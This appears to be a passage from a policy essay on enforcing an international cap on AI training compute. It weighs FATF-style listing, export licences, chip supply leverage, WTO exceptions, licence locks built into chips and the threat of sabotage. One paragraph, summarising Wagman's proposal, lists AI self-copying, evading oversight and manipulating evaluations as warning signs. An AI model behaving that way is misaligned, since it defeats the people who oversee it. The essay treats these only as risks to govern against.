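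In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The figure is uncertain, since listed countries often have other troubles that scare investors. Still, governments go to some lengths to get off the list. While Pakistan was listed, from 2018 to 2022, it passed new laws, and a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism.

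The lists have not stopped money laundering. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite an estimate that $3.1 trillion of illicit money moved through the financial system in 2023. Nobody knows what the total would have been without the task force, so the estimate is weak evidence against it. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny also point out that poorer countries struggle to pay for complex anti-laundering systems, so a country can end up on a list because it lacks trained staff.

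Powerful states have also stayed off the lists. In 2016, assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for preventing the misuse of anonymous companies, but the task force never listed it. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia have failed because listing requires a consensus of the members.

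### Wagman's proposal

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the task force's risk group, wants an AI pact modelled on the task force. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, September 2026) starts from a short list of outcomes that neither government wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission, evade oversight or help someone make a biological weapon. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, including AI doing much more AI research unaided, models trying harder to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in compute use. If the signs showed a dangerous ability arriving faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that verification will be imperfect and aims to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

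In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, published in May, Wagman (2026) describes a system in which panels of public and private experts would judge whether companies and states met shared criteria. Those that did would gain market access, while the others would face rising costs. Wagman argues that an understanding between the United States and China would be essential, but that only a wider coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

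Wagman has a good argument for preferring finance to nuclear weapons as a model, since private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that spans many countries, much as banks move money. But banks take the lists seriously partly because regulators can fine them. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas paid the United States almost $9 billion for moving money on behalf of countries under American sanctions. The companies that would have to cut off a country's AI supply are mostly American, or Chinese in the case of Chinese models and chips, and their own governments regulate them. Nvidia would not stop selling to American data centres because a panel had given the United States a poor rating. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so each could obstruct any G20 action against it.

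The warning signs are also hard to check from outside. The task force's assessors can read a statute and count prosecutions, but most of Wagman's signs appear only inside AI laboratories. Jumps in compute are the exception, and the methods for verifying a compute cap would also detect them.

Third states acting by themselves could plausibly put pressure on AI companies, but much less plausibly on either of the two powers if its government thinks its security is at stake. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes "demand-side governance", under which countries that control large markets, public purchasing, investment or energy have real influence over AI. An American developer that wants European customers or Gulf electricity, for example, might accept an inspection it would refuse at home. Hathaway and Shapiro list the difficulty of pressing a powerful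 state among the general limits of outcasting, because excluding a large member deprives everyone else of its contribution. They use this limit to explain why Antigua never used its right to retaliate against the United States over internet gambling. The right was worth $21 million a year, but Antigua bought 58% of its imports from the United States.

Wagman's pact would mostly bind smaller states, but it would still help against developers that dodge a cap by renting computing power abroad. If Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could lose access to chips for hosting an undeclared training run, their governments would have a reason to inspect their own data centres.

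They might also have another club to join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, also see China as aiming to build alternative institutions. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, never had a rival. For now, Beijing's club can offer models and training more easily than chips, because China is short of chips itself.

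### Export licences

Export licences are the form of outcasting closest to a compute treaty. A government lets a company sell controlled goods on conditions about who uses them and for what, and it can stop the sales if the buyer breaks those conditions. In the American system, as Jaffe describes it, the Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which it normally refuses to allow sales, and other lists for military users and buyers whose identity it can't confirm. According to China's WTO complaint, a trader may need to follow as many as 29 steps.

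The Chinese telecoms company ZTE came under this kind of pressure in 2018. It had admitted selling equipment containing American parts to Iran and had agreed to a settlement. The Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and in April it barred American firms from supplying the company. Within a month ZTE said that its main operations had stopped. In June, without a court ruling or the use of force, the company agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, replace its board and accept compliance officers chosen by Washington.

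The ban was fast and severe, but Trump intervened almost at once. In May, while the US and Chinese governments were negotiating over trade, he announced that he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business. Other states could reasonably conclude that the ban was open to bargaining.

American restrictions in 2019 and 2020 cut Huawei off from advanced chips, and its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. But the effect wore off, and in 2023 the company released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Licences work best against a single company that depends on foreign parts and has had no time to prepare.

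### Chips as leverage in late 2026

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. A handful of companies dominate each stage:

| Stage | Main suppliers | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chip-making equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
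| Manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Refined rare earths and gallium | Many Chinese firms | China |

If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan acted together, they could keep almost any country from getting advanced chips. China is the exception because it can make some of its own, but its factories lack ASML's most advanced machines and depend on older ones that produce fewer good chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the advanced machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's and might add a third to China's stock of AI compute this year, while the world's stock grows about 2.6 times.

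An embargo would not affect chips that have already arrived. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a government could put all of them on one job, they would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in under 12 days. The harm from an embargo would build up over years. At the current rate of growth, a country that received no new chips would lose about 60% of its share of world compute in one year. So an embargo would worry a government that plans to stay in the AI race, but not one that expects a single forbidden model to decide it.

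The United States also has fewer chips left to withhold from China than it once did. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that sanctions had little further effect on Burma because it was already isolated. Similarly, Washington already refuses to sell China the best chips, whether or not China keeps any AI agreement. Trump's announcement in December 2025 opened the way for sales of the H200 (Babic and Wong, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, 2026), but that is still the most advanced chip licensed for sale there. In November 2026 nine governments, including the United States, agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). To use chips to enforce a cap, Washington would first have to sell China more of them, which many American officials would oppose.

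Access to finished models may be easier to turn on and off. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*, a commentary from July 2026, describes a de facto American licensing regime in which officials use export controls to decide which models the public may use and which are limited to approved users. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a foreign customer the same day, and the customer is left without a copy. But the penalty is small for a country with good models of its own, and it fails entirely if developers publish the weights.

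China has leverage of its own. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries. That November, as part of a truce, Washington suspended a rule that had extended its Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, and Beijing suspended its newest controls. At the September 2026 summit the two countries extended the truce by two months, and the White House was still working to bring rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels" (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). China would probably respond the same way to an American chip embargo over a broken cap. A should therefore stockpile whatever B could withhold.

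### Would the suppliers need a security defence?

Members of a compute treaty can promise one another not to challenge agreed penalties at the WTO. A non-member has made no such promise, so suppliers that cut it off would need an exception to WTO rules.

A lawyer from the GATT secretariat advised the Montreal Protocol's drafters that Article XX, the general exception that covers public morals, could also cover their trade ban, because it allows measures necessary to protect human life or health. The drafters did not rely on the security exception, and no government has challenged the ban. Under Article XX, a panel can examine a measure closely, and the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same position. A refusal to sell chips to every state that rejects inspections could plausibly pass. A refusal aimed at one rival would look more like the American clean-energy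 bonus, which failed partly because it shut out friendly countries with no connection to the alleged wrong.

The suppliers could instead invoke Article XXI, as the United States has done in response to China's pending complaint over chip controls. They would then be defending their embargo with the same kind of unreviewable excuse that they want to deny to a state that breaks the cap.

The United States, South Korea and Taiwan could block an adverse WTO ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases. But if China challenged a Dutch or Japanese export ban on chip-making machines, the interim appeal arrangement could produce a binding award. The Netherlands and Japan, which make the equipment that is hardest to replace, are therefore the most exposed legally and have the strongest interest in a treaty clause that authorises cutting off supply.

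### Locks inside the chips

A supplier can withhold the next shipment, but chips already in the buyer's data centre keep working. Hathaway and Shapiro describe exclusion as easy when the benefit depends only on the excluders, as with diplomatic relations, but weaker when the excluded party has to cooperate, as when a port orders a substandard ship not to sail. A lock in the chip would let the supplier stop installed chips without the buyer's cooperation.

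Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed something like this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A secure part of the chip would let it run only with a current licence, a short message signed with the licensing authority's secret key. When the licence expired, the chip would stop or slow down until it received another. This is harder to evade than an off switch. An owner can block an off signal by unplugging a cable, but doing that here would keep the chip from receiving its next licence.

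The right licence length depends on how quickly B could finish a forbidden run. A million reference chips do 3 x 10^26 FLOP in a week, about 30% of a run at the cap, so a weekly licence would expire well before B could finish. A monthly licence would be too long, because the same chips could finish the run in 23 days.

If A alone controlled the lock, B would have to trust A not to use it in an unrelated crisis, just as it would if A held a switch in B's data centres. A hacker who stole the key could also shut down B's hospitals, banks and chatbots. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Requiring both A and B to approve would not help, because B would never vote to lock its own chips.

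One solution is to divide the key among A, B and three outside institutions, and to require signatures from any three of them for a new licence. A could then stop B's chips only if at least two outsiders also refused to sign, and B could not override them. The same arrangement would cover A's chips. A grace period of a few days would protect both sides against a lost connection, but each day of it would let a million chips do another 4% of a forbidden run.

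Buyers may refuse such chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that it could and published a statement opposing kill switches. A lock would give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. It would also not affect the millions of chips already in use, and B's engineers might find a way to remove it.

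Hardware can support an agreement without giving anyone the power to switch chips off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips with built-in rules that states could use to reassure each other, for instance that their AI projects will not upset the balance of power or undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent. To enforce the cap, such chips would not work on a run above 10^27 FLOP, whoever owned them. Nobody could abuse this rule in an unrelated dispute, but it would have to be simple enough to build into a chip, and both sides would have to trust the maker.

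### Threatening sabotage or force

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that even without a treaty, great powers already deter each other from seeking a decisive lead in AI. If one state seemed close to such a lead, its rivals could spy on the project, covertly damage it, attack its power supply or ultimately bomb its data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They want governments to make it stable by communicating their red lines, building data centres away from cities and starting with the mildest forms of sabotage.

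The argument has some force. A cyberattack that ruined a training run would remove the gain from cheating, and destroying the chips would add a heavy cost, about $3 billion for 100,000 H100s. Trade sanctions would take longer to do either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sceptical of such deterrence but accepts that it could delay very advanced AI and so leave more time to solve safety problems. It also notes that an open race carries its own risk of escalation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

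But sabotage has to succeed during the training run, because afterwards the developer can copy the model to places nobody knows about. With a million chips, that leaves 23 days. *Against racing to AGI* argues that cyberattacks may not always do enough damage, and that better chips and algorithms will probably make the arrangement temporary. It also warns that someone in the chain of command could miss an order to stand down. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, largely because rivals can't see each other's progress clearly enough to know when to act. Intelligence agencies had much more time to assess Iraq's weapons and still misjudged them.

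Attacks have also led states to hide their programmes. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraqi sources that Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in 1981 led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme with more staff and money. If A attacked B, A's inspectors would risk losing access, as the IAEA's did in Iran, and A's whole case against B depends on their findings.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows force as a last resort, under the name Protective Actions. A party with "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of it may sabotage the project, or seize or destroy the chips. Except in emergencies, the party should first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It must keep harm to civilians low where practical and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

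These limits are sensible, but the clause has the same flaw as a self-judging security exception, with worse consequences. A state may act without the approval of the treaty's council, so it decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. A government that feared a rival's ordinary data centres could accept weak evidence and attack them. The draft describes such attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, but states cannot widen the Charter's rules by a separate treaty, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority. They also cannot consent to an attack on behalf of a country that has not signed the treaty.

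The argument for including the clause is that some governments would attack anyway if they believed a rival's project threatened human survival, and written limits might restrain them. That could be right for a treaty meant to prevent extinction. But the clause seems more dangerous than a breach of a 10^27 FLOP cap that A and B may raise or abandon.

A and B could adopt the opposite rule for sites on the register. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January, through several military crises. A similar promise would protect every data centre that B declared and opened to inspectors. It would not protect hidden sites, which would give B a reason to declare them.
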